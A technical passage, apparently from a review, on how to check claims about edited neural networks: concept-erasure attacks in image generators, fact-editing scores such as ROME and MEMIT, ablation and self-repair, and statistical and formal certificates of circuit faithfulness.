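Someone who tried only the first attack would have concluded that almost every erasure was sound. The selected features never met the recovery standard for Van Gogh, but a learned embedding restored his style in every test picture from one of the same models. Shi and colleagues write that a negative result from their probe is "never a certificate that the concept is gone".

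Finally, the tester should define failure in advance by specifying the detector, the score, the number of attempts and the margin over a control. Otherwise one person could report the 7 cats in 48 pictures as a recovery and another could report them as a successful erasure.

### Recovering a concept or supplying it

A defender of the erasure method can object that an attacker with enough freedom puts the concept into the model instead of finding it there. This is a serious objection to the result above 90 per cent, because an inverted latent comes from a picture of the concept that was supposed to be erased, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that it retains information about that concept. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the latent contains 16,384 numbers, enough to hold much of the picture's layout. A model that had never learned what an aeroplane is might still turn such a latent back into the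 aeroplane it came from.

Learned embeddings raise the same doubt, because their original purpose was to let users add new subjects, such as their own pets, from a few photographs. Text prompts carry less information, but they raise it too. A prompt that describes round black ears, red shorts and white gloves may lead a model to draw something a judge calls Mickey Mouse, even if the model's training data contained no images of him.

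Shi and colleagues found direct evidence that their added direction supplies part of the concept. When they applied an early version of the cat direction to 40 prompts for dogs, the detector found cats in 29 of the pictures, compared with 2 without the direction and 3 with a random one. However, the direction is the same at every point in the picture, so it can't specify where the ears and legs go. It could spread fur over the whole picture without the edited model arranging anything, but when a complete cat appears in the right place, the model has presumably supplied the arrangement.

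An attack that brings back an erased concept may be recovering something the edit left behind or supplying the concept itself. Running the same attack, with the same budget and detector, on a model that never learned the concept can separate these explanations. Random features and directions for other concepts can't, because they don't carry the concept's own information. They only rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would bring the concept back. A learned embedding produced cats in 89 per cent of test pictures from UCE's edited model. A rate of 85 per cent on a model trained without cats would mean that the attack was supplying nearly everything, while a rate of 5 per cent would mean that most of the success came from something the edit had left behind.

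That control requires a reference model retrained without the erased concept, and retraining a large image generator takes a lot of compute. An approximation that takes less is to run the same attack on the edited model for a concept that was certainly absent from its training data, such as a newly designed toy animal. If the erased concept is cats and the attack produces the toy as readily as it produces a cat, its success is not evidence that the model retained the concept of cats. The comparison is imperfect because some subjects are easier to teach than others, so the toy should be about as complex as a cat.

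How much this distinction matters depends on the claim. If a company promises that its users can't make the model draw a certain character, a successful attack available to those users refutes the promise, even if the attack supplies the character. The same attack is evidence against a claim that the model no longer contains the character only to the extent that it works better on that model than on one that never contained the character.

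## Fact edits scored on the prompts used to make them

The usual scores for a fact edit test the model with the same wording that the editing tool used to make the edit, and the standard way of computing them also gave the model parts of the answer. A fact edit seems easier to check than an erasure, because anyone can ask the edited model for the particular new answer it should give, while it is hard to show that something is absent.

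### Writing one fact into one matrix

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which many later editors build on. Suppose the aim is to make a language model output "Paris" instead of "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle. Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward block, which first turns the activations at a token into a vector k, called the key. The block then multiplies k by a matrix W to produce the value, which the model adds to its activations.

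To find where to edit, Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored single activations from an undisturbed run. Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, was especially effective at recovering the answer, and the feed-forward blocks contributed most of this effect. ROME edits one of these blocks.

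It first computes k*, the average key at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value v* that makes "Paris" likely after "The Space Needle is located in the city of" when it replaces the block's output at that token. A second term in the objective discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, ROME replaces W with

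Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ/(u·k*), where u = C⁻¹k*.

The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer produces on ordinary text. The edited matrix sends k* to v* while changing the values of those ordinary keys as little as possible. The change has rank one, meaning it is a column multiplied by a row.

Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, k* is (2, 1) and v* is (2, 5). Then u = (0.5, 1), u·k* = 2 and v* − Wk* = (0, 4), which gives

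Ŵ = [1 0; 1 3].

Multiplying this by (2, 1) gives (2, 5), as required.

### One layer's output for one key

A checker can therefore confirm the constraint Ŵk* = v* with one matrix-vector product, which takes about 10 million multiplications for GPT-2 XL, one of the models that Meng and colleagues edited. The check can catch bugs. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a corrected version of ROME because the original implementation handled its keys inconsistently. If different keys enter different parts of the formula, the factors no longer cancel and the product generally does not equal v*.

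As with the golf-ball equation for image generators, an accepted check certifies only one layer's output for one vector. It doesn't show that v* is good, and it doesn't limit the effect on other subjects, because any other key k receives the fraction (u·k)/(u·k*) of the change. In the example, a subject with the key (2, −1) receives none of the change, and one with the key (1, 1) receives 75 per cent.

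Even a prompt about the Space Needle rarely produces exactly k*, because k* is an average. Certifying the model's answers would also require accounting for the later layers, for instance by bounding how far the edit moves the outputs or by proving a result for a whole region of inputs.

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares compromise between new and old associations. In the example above, its formula for a single layer would move the output only two thirds of the way to the target, to about (2, 3.67). MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and recomputes the remaining gap after each one. A checker can still confirm that each matrix is the best compromise, but the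 user has to measure how far the output remains from the target.

### Scores that share the edit's target

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts for testing editors. Three of its scores became standard. The results below are for GPT-2 XL, with each edit made separately.

| Score | Prompt | Success means | Shared with ROME's objective | Before (%) | After ROME (%) |
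|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The edit prompt | New answer more probable than old | Prompt and new answer | 22.2 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrase | Rewordings of it | New answer more probable than old | New answer | 24.7 | 96.4 |
| Neighbourhood | Same question about similar subjects | Old answer more probable than new | Neither | 78.1 | 75.4 |

Efficacy is measured on the same prompt used to make the edit. ROME chose v* to make the new answer probable after that prompt, so a high score shows mainly that the optimisation and the write to the matrix worked. Paraphrase scores are better evidence because the wording is new, and neighbourhood scores are an independent, if narrow, test of whether the edit left other facts intact. Efficacy alone is not enough, because ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J, a larger model, reached 100 per cent efficacy while reducing the neighbourhood score from 83.0 to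 10.3 per cent.

All three scores compare only two answers. If the edited model gave "Paris" a probability of 2 per cent, "Seattle" 1 per cent and "London" 60 per cent, the edit would count as a success, although the model would usually answer "London".

### Supplying the answer during the test

Many later studies scored answers token by token, with a procedure called teacher forcing. Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each name is one token. If the model's first choice is "Albert", that token counts as wrong, but the model then receives "Wilhelm" in its place and predicts the next token. It may easily produce "Conrad" and "Röntgen" from there, so it scores two out of three for an answer that would have begun with "Albert". Scoring also stops at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model would have written after that doesn't count.

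Yang and colleagues collected 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets and used six editing methods to correct the ones a model had answered wrongly. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96 per cent. When the edited Llama-2-7b-chat generated its answers freely and another language model judged them, the average success rate was 38.5 per cent. Success on CounterFact also fell, from 96.5 to 55.7 per cent on average over three models, so the new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

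To find the cause, they changed one part of the scoring at a time on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | WISE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tokens supplied, correct length | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 90.8 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 96.7 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 76.5 |
| A language model judges the answer | 95.4 | 88.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 |
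| Model decides when to stop | 47.8 | 46.1 | 20.2 | 4.6 |
| Instructions precede the question | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 10.8 |

Most of the drop in success rates came from letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own. Some edited models repeated the right answer over and over, and others contradicted it. For example, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, one began with the target answer, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The low rates therefore combine failures to learn the fact with failures to stop after stating it. Both matter to a user, but only the first means that the edit didn't store the fact. Running the unedited model on questions it can already answer, with the same stopping rule, would show how much of the rambling the edit caused.

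### A thousand edits in a row

Facts change continually, so a model would need one edit after another to stay current. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time, average success in free generation dropped to about 10 per cent. Most of the remaining successes came from fine-tuning. ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2 per cent of the questions.

Newer methods do better, though not reliably. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that preserved keys don't use, much like the double-projection method for image generators. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested it with free generation on Llama-3.1-8B. After a long sequence of edits, the model gave the new answer to 69.5 per cent of the edit prompts and 55.5 per cent of the paraphrases, while ROME's success rates had fallen to nearly zero.

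AlphaEdit scored only 8.4 per cent on unrelated questions, but this should be compared with the unedited model's score. A model trained for step-by-step reasoning scored only 15.5 per cent on such questions before editing and 8 per cent after AlphaEdit. A system that retrieved the new facts from a text store, without changing the weights, outperformed every weight editor but answered more slowly.

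A sequence of edits can also ruin a model without lowering the usual scores. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits with each of five combinations of model and editor. Three combinations, including AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, ended up at chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Edit success, which is scored by comparing two candidate answers, remained at 100 per cent, and the neighbourhood tests looked normal. Anand computed the statistics behind AlphaEdit and MEMIT from a smaller sample than in their published settings, which may have contributed to the collapses.

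One gentle form of fine-tuning left the model's MMLU score unchanged at 62.75 per cent, but its accuracy on another test fell from 59.2 to 47.1 per cent. In that test, Anand asked the model about unedited facts and gave it a correct, an outdated and a misleading document with each question.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) finds that models edited sequentially still forget earlier edits and lose general abilities, and that editing all the facts in one batch preserves more. A success rate measured after a single edit, or after one large batch, is therefore weak evidence about a model updated every week.

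### What else should change with the fact

If a model has learned that someone's mother tongue is English, it shouldn't complete "The mother tongue of this person is not" with "English". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods on such prompts. After MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B with CounterFact data, the model gave the new answer to 98.2 per cent of the plain prompts and 69.4 per cent of the negated ones. When they made the edits from negated sentences, such as "is not English", the model still answered 81.5 per cent of the plain questions with the negated word, "English" in this example. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edits mostly tie the subject's name to the target word. The effect depends on the data, and with another dataset the model gave the new answer to only 6.2 per cent of negated prompts after MEMIT edits.

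Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use the term "ripple effects" for the further changes that an edit implies. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe, and Carminowe as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name. It should include Carminowe when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which requires identifying the founder as Prince. It should include Carminowe's profession when asked for the professions of Prince's siblings. It should still name Tyka Nelson, Prince's real sister, as his sister, and its answer about who his mother is should not change.

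ROME's constraint covers none of these questions directly. It stores a value for the key at the end of "Prince", but the reversed question produces the key for "Carminowe". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so the reverse needs a second edit. The question about the record company never mentions Prince, so none of its tokens produces his key.

Cohen and colleagues tested only edits that had succeeded on the edit prompt, and only questions whose original answers the model had known. Average accuracy for ROME, MEMIT and a third editor, MEND, was between 38 and 66 per cent, depending on the model and the type of fact. On GPT-2, ROME correctly answered 26.5 per cent of questions about logical consequences, such as the reversed question, and about 38 per cent of questions that required two steps. Accuracy was much higher on questions that used another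 name for the subject, at least 86.8 per cent in every setting. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing any weights, beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA.

An answer can also begin with the new fact and end with the old one. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) gives an example in which the edited model stated the new fact as the first step in answering a two-step question, then retracted it and answered from the old one. Ren and colleagues saw similar reversals in a model trained to reason before answering. A test that cut off the output after the first few words would have counted these edits as successes.

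Ripple effects also make the specification hard to write. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 54 relations and followed the consequences for at most two steps, so an edit that passed all their questions would still be untested on more distant consequences.

### Keeping an edit only if it wins on fresh tasks

A user can directly test the more modest claim that an edit does more good than harm on a stated kind of task. Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Kolpona* for edits that improve a model's ability to design computer chips in code. They rewrote single neurons to stop the model from making recurrent mistakes, such as repeating the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

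Each proposed edit was tested by running the original and edited models on the same practice tasks, with the same random seeds. None of these tasks had been used to build the edit. Tasks that both models solve, or that neither solves, don't help to choose between them, so the exact McNemar test uses only n₁₀, the number that only the edited model solves, and n₀₁, the number that only the original solves. If the edit is no more likely to help than to harm, each of these m = n₁₀ + n₀₁ tasks favours the edited model with probability at most one half. The p-value is the chance of at least n₁₀ heads in m tosses of a fair coin.

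Suppose only the edited model solves 12 tasks and only the original solves 2. Of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sequences of 14 tosses, 91 have exactly 12 heads, 14 have 13 and one has 14, so

p = (91 + 14 + 1)/16,384 ≈ 0.0065.

A useless edit would do this well less than once in 150 tests. Suppose there were 200 tasks and both models solved another 100, bringing the totals to 112 and 102. If these were treated as results from two separate sets of tasks, the difference would be only about one standard error, because the comparison would include the variation in difficulty between tasks that pairing removes.

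Anyone with both models, the tasks, the seeds and the scoring program can recompute the counts and the sum. Like the randomized checkers for matrix products, the test has a known chance of accepting a false claim, provided that the tasks are independent, their number is fixed in advance, and they are chosen without favouring the edit. Acceptance is then evidence that the edit raises the average success rate on the distribution those tasks came from. The edit may still worsen results on some tasks, as it did on two here, and the test gives no assurance about other kinds of task.

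Farazi and colleagues also prove that the average gain can't exceed the share of tasks on which the edit changes the output. Randomly chosen questions would therefore be nearly useless for testing a fact edit, because very few concern the fact. It would be better to have someone who hasn't seen the edit prompts write questions about the fact's consequences, such as the one about the founder of Paisley Park Records.

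Questions that the edit shouldn't affect need a separate test. A fact edit isn't expected to improve the answers to these questions, and in a combined average, gains on other questions could hide losses on these. The earlier calculation for 300 clean answers applies here to questions that the original model answers correctly.

Reusing the tasks to choose among edits invalidates the guarantee. If each of 20 useless edits has a 0.65 per cent chance of winning by 12 to 2 or better, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one wins by that much is about 12 per cent. With 100 attempts it is about 48 per cent. Multiplying the p-value by the number of attempts corrects for this, but with 20 attempts it raises 0.0065 to 0.13, which is no longer convincing. Testing the chosen edit once on a second set of tasks avoids the problem, as it does when choosing among MANCE's rounds. Designing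 the next edit to fix the failures of the last is also selection, and it is harder to correct for because nobody can count the attempts.

Farazi and colleagues screened single edits with a looser rule. An edit had to remove its target mistake, introduce no new type of mistake and win more tasks than it lost. With 14 decisive tasks, a useless edit would meet the last condition about 40 per cent of the time, so they applied the exact test to the accumulated edits afterwards.

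On a public benchmark, the edits raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 31.7 to 55.4 per cent. The model did better on 63 tasks and worse on 9. But a failure in the first benchmark run prompted the second round of edits, so Farazi and colleagues describe the later runs as "test-informed". Benchmarks they never used while building the edits give better evidence. Success doubled from 19 to 38 per cent on one and stayed at 11.7 per cent on another.

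## Ablation as evidence that a component does a job

Researchers usually ablate a component to learn what it does, whereas they edit a fact to change what the model says. They replace the component's output with some other value, run the model, and compare the result with an ordinary run. In language models the component is often an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. If the model stops naming the right person when a head is ablated, the head may have supplied the name, but this result alone doesn't prove it.

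Ablating a head does not directly show that the head performs a particular function. Researchers can easily confirm that the head was off by recording its output during the run and comparing it with the intended replacement. They can also check whether the model's behaviour changed on the chosen inputs by running each input twice, with and without the ablation. But they have to infer that the head performs the function, and that inference can be wrong in either direction. The replacement value may push the network into a state it never normally enters, so that performance drops for reasons unrelated to the head's job. Alternatively, later layers may compensate, so that performance holds up even though the head was doing the job.

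### One circuit, three scores

The usual replacements for a component's output are zero, its average over a dataset (mean ablation), and its value on another randomly chosen input (resample ablation). Researchers use the same replacements to test a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly produces a behaviour. They keep the circuit, replace everything else, and measure how closely the modified network reproduces the full network's behaviour. This score, called the circuit's faithfulness, can depend heavily on which replacement they use.

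Suppose a network answers yes whenever x + a + |b| is greater than 1.1. Component X outputs x, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across inputs. Component A outputs a, which is 0.4 on every input, and component B outputs b, which is 0.2 or −0.2 equally often. Since a + |b| is always 0.6, the network answers yes exactly when x is above 0.5. The proposed circuit is X alone.

| Replacement for A and B | Values used | Circuit answers yes when | Agreement with the full network (%) |
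|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 and 0 | never | 50 |
| Mean | 0.4 and 0 | x > 0.7 | 80 |
| Resampled | 0.4 and ±0.2 | x > 0.5 | 100 |

Zero ablation removes A's constant, which the network depends on even though it carries no information about the input. Mean ablation keeps the constant but sets b to 0, a value that B never produces. The right score is 100 per cent if the claim is that only X carries relevant information about the input, and 50 per cent if the claim is that the network would work with A and B deleted.

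Resampling has its own weakness because it gives the later layers false information as well as removing the original information. For example, a head that normally carries the name "Mary" will carry a different name after resampling. The result also depends on which input supplies the replacement, so the experimenter has to average over many inputs.

A 2024 study by Joseph Miller and colleagues, cited in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), found that faithfulness scores for real circuits in language models also depend on the ablation method, which makes studies harder to compare.

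### Later layers that compensate

Each component of a language model adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. The last step turns this total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can calculate a component's direct effect, which is how much it adds directly to the logit of the correct token. If no later component depended on its output, removing the component would lower the logit by about that amount.

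Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the discrepancy:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Something later in the network has made up for three fifths of the lost direct effect.

Kevin Wang and colleagues first noticed this behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They had it complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. A few "name mover" heads copy the name to the end of the sentence, but when the researchers ablated them, other heads partly compensated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39 per cent of this self-repair to two heads that normally suppress a name that earlier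 heads have promoted. With the name movers ablated, these two heads had less to suppress, which offset part of the loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts from CounterFact and replaced an attention layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. In their illustrative cases, layer 20, a later attention layer, then contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the answer's score, now lowered it less. For most prompts and layers, the ablation lowered the answer's score by less than the layer's direct effect, although one would expect it to lower the score by at least that much, since ablating a layer can also break whatever depends on it. The model had been trained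 without dropout, a common technique that switches off parts of a network at random and would have been an obvious explanation for such backups.

Rushing and Nanda extended the finding to single heads and ordinary text, testing most of their models on a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. A simple correction, such as assuming that later layers always restore 70 per cent of the loss, therefore won't work.

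Some of the repair happens without any other component changing its output. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. When a head in the last layer affects nothing else,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

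If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in the divisor therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30 per cent of self-repair.

The replacement value matters here too. Ablating one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest, shrank the divisor on 91 per cent of tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same model could raise the correct logit even where the head had been helping.

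*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how a model recovers from corrupted input, a related kind of repair. To test whether particular heads are responsible, it ablates four, six or all eight heads in a layer by making each attend equally to every position so far. An ablated head can no longer select information by content, but it still writes an average of the text so far into the residual stream. This disables the head less completely than setting its output to zero, so results from the two kinds of ablation aren't directly comparable.

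Because of self-repair, a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component does little. Ablating it together with its suspected backups is a better test. McGrath and colleagues say multiple ablations would also be needed to tell whether the compensating layer only restores the logit or also replaces the information the ablated layer passed on.

### An average over stated inputs and interventions

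The claim that behaviour changed can at least be made precise. Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity, requires the evaluator to state three things: a distribution D of inputs, a distribution Π of interventions, and a score Y between 0 and 1. The reported quantity is then

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π,

which is the average score over everything that might have been tested. The experiment only estimates it.

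One such score measures recovery. The evaluator runs the model on a corrupted prompt but copies in the outputs of chosen heads from a run on the clean prompt. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one, and 3 after copying. Copying has recovered (3 − (−2))/(4 − (−2)), or 83 per cent, of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The framework limits scores to between 0 and 1, so a patch that overshoots the clean value gets the same score as one that matches it exactly.

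If the evaluator fixes the number of tests n in advance and draws them independently, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average of the n scores is within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 scores and δ = 0.05, this is √(3.689/2,000), or about 0.043. Scanning all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and reporting the best one requires more caution. Dividing δ by 144 makes every interval hold at once and widens each to ±0.066.

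The guarantee fails if the evaluator looks at the results every hundred tests and stops as soon as they clear some threshold, because each look is another chance for a lucky streak to clear it. A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval after every test. With probability 95 per cent, all of these intervals contain θ, so the evaluator may stop at any time for any reason. The simplest construction assigns an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) to the interval after n tests. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these probabilities add up to δ. After 1,000 tests the interval is ±0.095, more than twice as wide as the fixed-sample one.

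A second construction is often much tighter. For each candidate value m of the average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of capital and multiplies it by 1 + λ(Y − m) after each score Y, where λ is a bet chosen before seeing the score. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore discard every m for which the capital reaches 20. For example, if every score is 1, m is 0.9 and λ is at its maximum of 0.5, each test multiplies the capital by 1.05, and the capital passes 20 after 62 tests. In Asiaee's experiments, when a network was compared with an identical copy of itself, certifying an average of at least 0.90 took 64 tests with this construction and 889 with the simpler sequence.

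The main experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits. Asiaee simplified it by keeping only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer, then tested whether the simplified network behaved like the original under intervention. Each test drew two images and, with probability p for each retained unit, replaced the unit's value on the first image with its value on the second. It did this in both networks and checked whether they output the same digit.

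With half of the units kept, the best simplified network agreed with the original in 99.0 per cent of tests at p = 0.1. Certifying a fidelity of at least 0.90 took 64 tests with betting and 1,141 with the simpler sequence. At p = 0.5, the same simplified network agreed in only 68.9 per cent of tests, and no simplification reached 0.90. A claim that the network is "99 per cent faithful" therefore needs to state the distribution of interventions. Fidelity also depends on the score used. In another comparison at p = 0.5, Asiaee measured a fidelity of 0.674 by counting matching answers and 0.578 by comparing the predicted probabilities.

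Evaluators often want to concentrate on suspected weak points. The framework permits this if they weight each result to correct for how often they chose that intervention, so that θ still refers to Π. This didn't save any tests in these experiments. Certifying a fidelity of 0.90 took 131 tests with weighting and 64 with plain random sampling. Plain random sampling also had the lowest median number of tests when the aim was to show that a fidelity was low.

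On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9 and 97.2 per cent of the difference. After 2,000 tests, the betting intervals were about ±0.005, compared with ±0.070 for the simpler sequence. Certifying a recovery of at least 0.95 took 357 tests for the 13-head circuit and 840 for the 3-head circuit. These results measure precisely how much the heads recover, but we can't tell from them whether the other ten heads matter, because three heads recover almost as much as thirteen. Asiaee says that the framework doesn't address whether the chosen explanation captures the network's causal structure.

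### Circuits proved faithful over a region

A circuit can score well on average and still fail on some inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the average with a proof that covers every input in a region. The region is all images that differ from one of a few given images by at most ε in each pixel. A circuit is input-robust if, with the removed components held at fixed values, its logit for the correct class stays within δ of the full network's for every image in the region.

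To prove this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into a single network that feeds the same image to both. They then give it to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. To find a circuit, they start with the full network and go through its components one by one, removing each if the verifier can prove that the property still holds without it. The ordinary method searches the same way but tests only the given images.

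| Network's task | Components | Circuit size, ordinary method | Of these circuits, robust over the region (%) | Circuit size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

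The proved circuits are only slightly larger, and the proofs cover the entire region. But both the region and the networks are small. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, about a ten-thousandth of GPT-2 Small's 124 million. Its region allowed each pixel to change by 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues enlarged this to 0.05, the proved circuits contained 29 of the 31 neurons on average. Proving that such a circuit agrees with the full network explains very little.

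They also address the choice of replacement value. A circuit is patching-robust if it stays within δ of the network on the given images when the removed components take any values the network itself would produce on some image in the region. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this standard. Neither replacement was clearly better, since none of the differences between them reached two standard errors. The search that required a proof of patching-robustness found circuits of about the same size, all of which met the standard.

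Even an exact proof that a circuit is faithful doesn't establish how the network gets its answer. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network that takes two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of six components with ⊕, which returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The components output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0. The repeated terms cancel, so the network always outputs x₂. The component that outputs x₂ is a faithful circuit by itself, but so is a pair of other components that output x₁ and x₁⊕x₂. Both circuits pass a check of all four possible inputs, so passing cannot show which of them is the network's mechanism.

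The toy network also shows why removing components one at a time can leave superfluous ones behind. In the circuit x₂, x₁, x₁, deleting any single component changes the output, but deleting both copies of x₁ does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search leaves no removable group of components under two conditions. The circuit must be required to be both input-robust and patching-robust, and any mixture of activations from two different inputs must also arise from some single input. Two neurons that always carry the same value violate the second condition, because a mixture could give them different values. The proof that the circuit is faithful still applies to a network with such duplicates, but the circuit may contain superfluous components.

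### A correct procedure that certified a wrong explanation

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with a list of every explanation under consideration and run interventions until the remaining explanations agree.

Their networks take as input three handwritten digits in red or green ink: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits from 5 to 9 count as large and the rest as small. The pointer selects the left digit if the pointer is small and the right digit if it is large, and the network should output whether the selected digit is large. A separate part of the network processes each digit and passes on a single bit. In all the images the auditor observes, large digits are red and small ones green, so observations alone cannot show whether a bit encodes size or colour. The bit might also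 be 1 only for digits that are both large and red, or for digits that are either. With four possibilities for each of three digits, there are 4³ = 64 candidate explanations.

The auditor can recolour a digit, swap it for one of the other size, or overwrite a bit inside the network. At each step the procedure finds an intervention for which the remaining candidate explanations make different predictions, runs it on the network, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong answer. It stops when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every intervention with up to a set number of changes, such as two. If the true explanation was on the original list, it is never discarded, so the shared predictions are correct for all of those interventions, including the ones nobody ran.

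This is a certificate in the strict sense. Edits to the image alone allow 21 interventions of one or two changes, so a checker needs at most 64 × 21 = 1,344 predictions to confirm that the surviving candidates agree. The procedure never needed more than six interventions to reach that agreement, which is the fewest that can separate 64 candidates with yes-or-no answers.

In 53,496 runs where the true explanation was on the list, every certificate was correct. So was every certificate in 12,000 runs on a harder version with six digits and 4,096 candidates. The theorem guarantees this result, so the runs are mainly evidence that the software works. The same is true of the linear probe's score of exactly 0.5 on LEACE's own data.

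Khanzadeh and colleagues then built ten networks with a bypass. The pointer's bit correctly encodes the pointer's size, but the output does not use that bit and depends instead on a second route that responds to the pointer's colour. A probe trained on the bit would support the intended explanation, and the networks make no mistakes on ordinary images. None of the 64 candidates describes these networks, because in every candidate the pointer's bit determines which digit the network selects.

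In one run, the auditor had learned about the pointer and the right digit and needed to make the network select the left one. It flipped the pointer's bit, which would have worked under any of the candidates, but the flip had no effect and the network kept reporting the right digit. The auditor tried a left digit that was small and red and one that was large and green, and got yes both times, so it wrongly certified that the left digit's bit is 1 for anything large or red.

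The elimination steps and the stopping test were all valid, but the certificate was false because it relied on the incorrect assumption that one of the 64 candidates was true. The procedure could not detect this error because it only runs interventions for which the candidates predict different results, and they all predict that the pointer's bit matters. For interventions of up to two changes, every certificate issued for these networks was false when the auditor could overwrite bits. When the auditor could only edit images, every certificate was correct, because those certificates concerned only how the output responds to the image. The bypass resembles the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which are also a second route that a simple explanation omits.

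Khanzadeh and colleagues also ran a small test that did not depend on the assumption. They made 20 further interventions, chosen at random rather than to separate candidates, and the results contradicted 93 per cent of the false certificates. In a version of the task with continuous shades of ink, 20 random interventions contradicted only 69 per cent. If a certificate is wrong about 5 per cent of interventions, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 random ones will all miss the error, and it takes about 60 to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

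## Proving that an edit removed a skill across a whole input region

Khanzadeh and colleagues' certificates were false for networks that worked in a way their list of explanations didn't include. A proof about an edited network's outputs avoids this problem because it depends on the weights, not on any explanation of them. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) construct such proofs for small networks, showing that for every input in a region, one skill is absent after an edit and another still works. They also prove that no fixed testing procedure that only runs the network and looks at its answers can establish that the first skill is absent across the region.

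### Removal, preservation and the certified radius

Their smallest networks take two numbers between 0 and 1, x₀ and x₁, and pass them through 16 ReLU neurons to two outputs, one per skill. A skill fires when its output is above zero. Skill A should fire when x₀ is above 0.5, and skill B should fire when x₁ is above 0.5.

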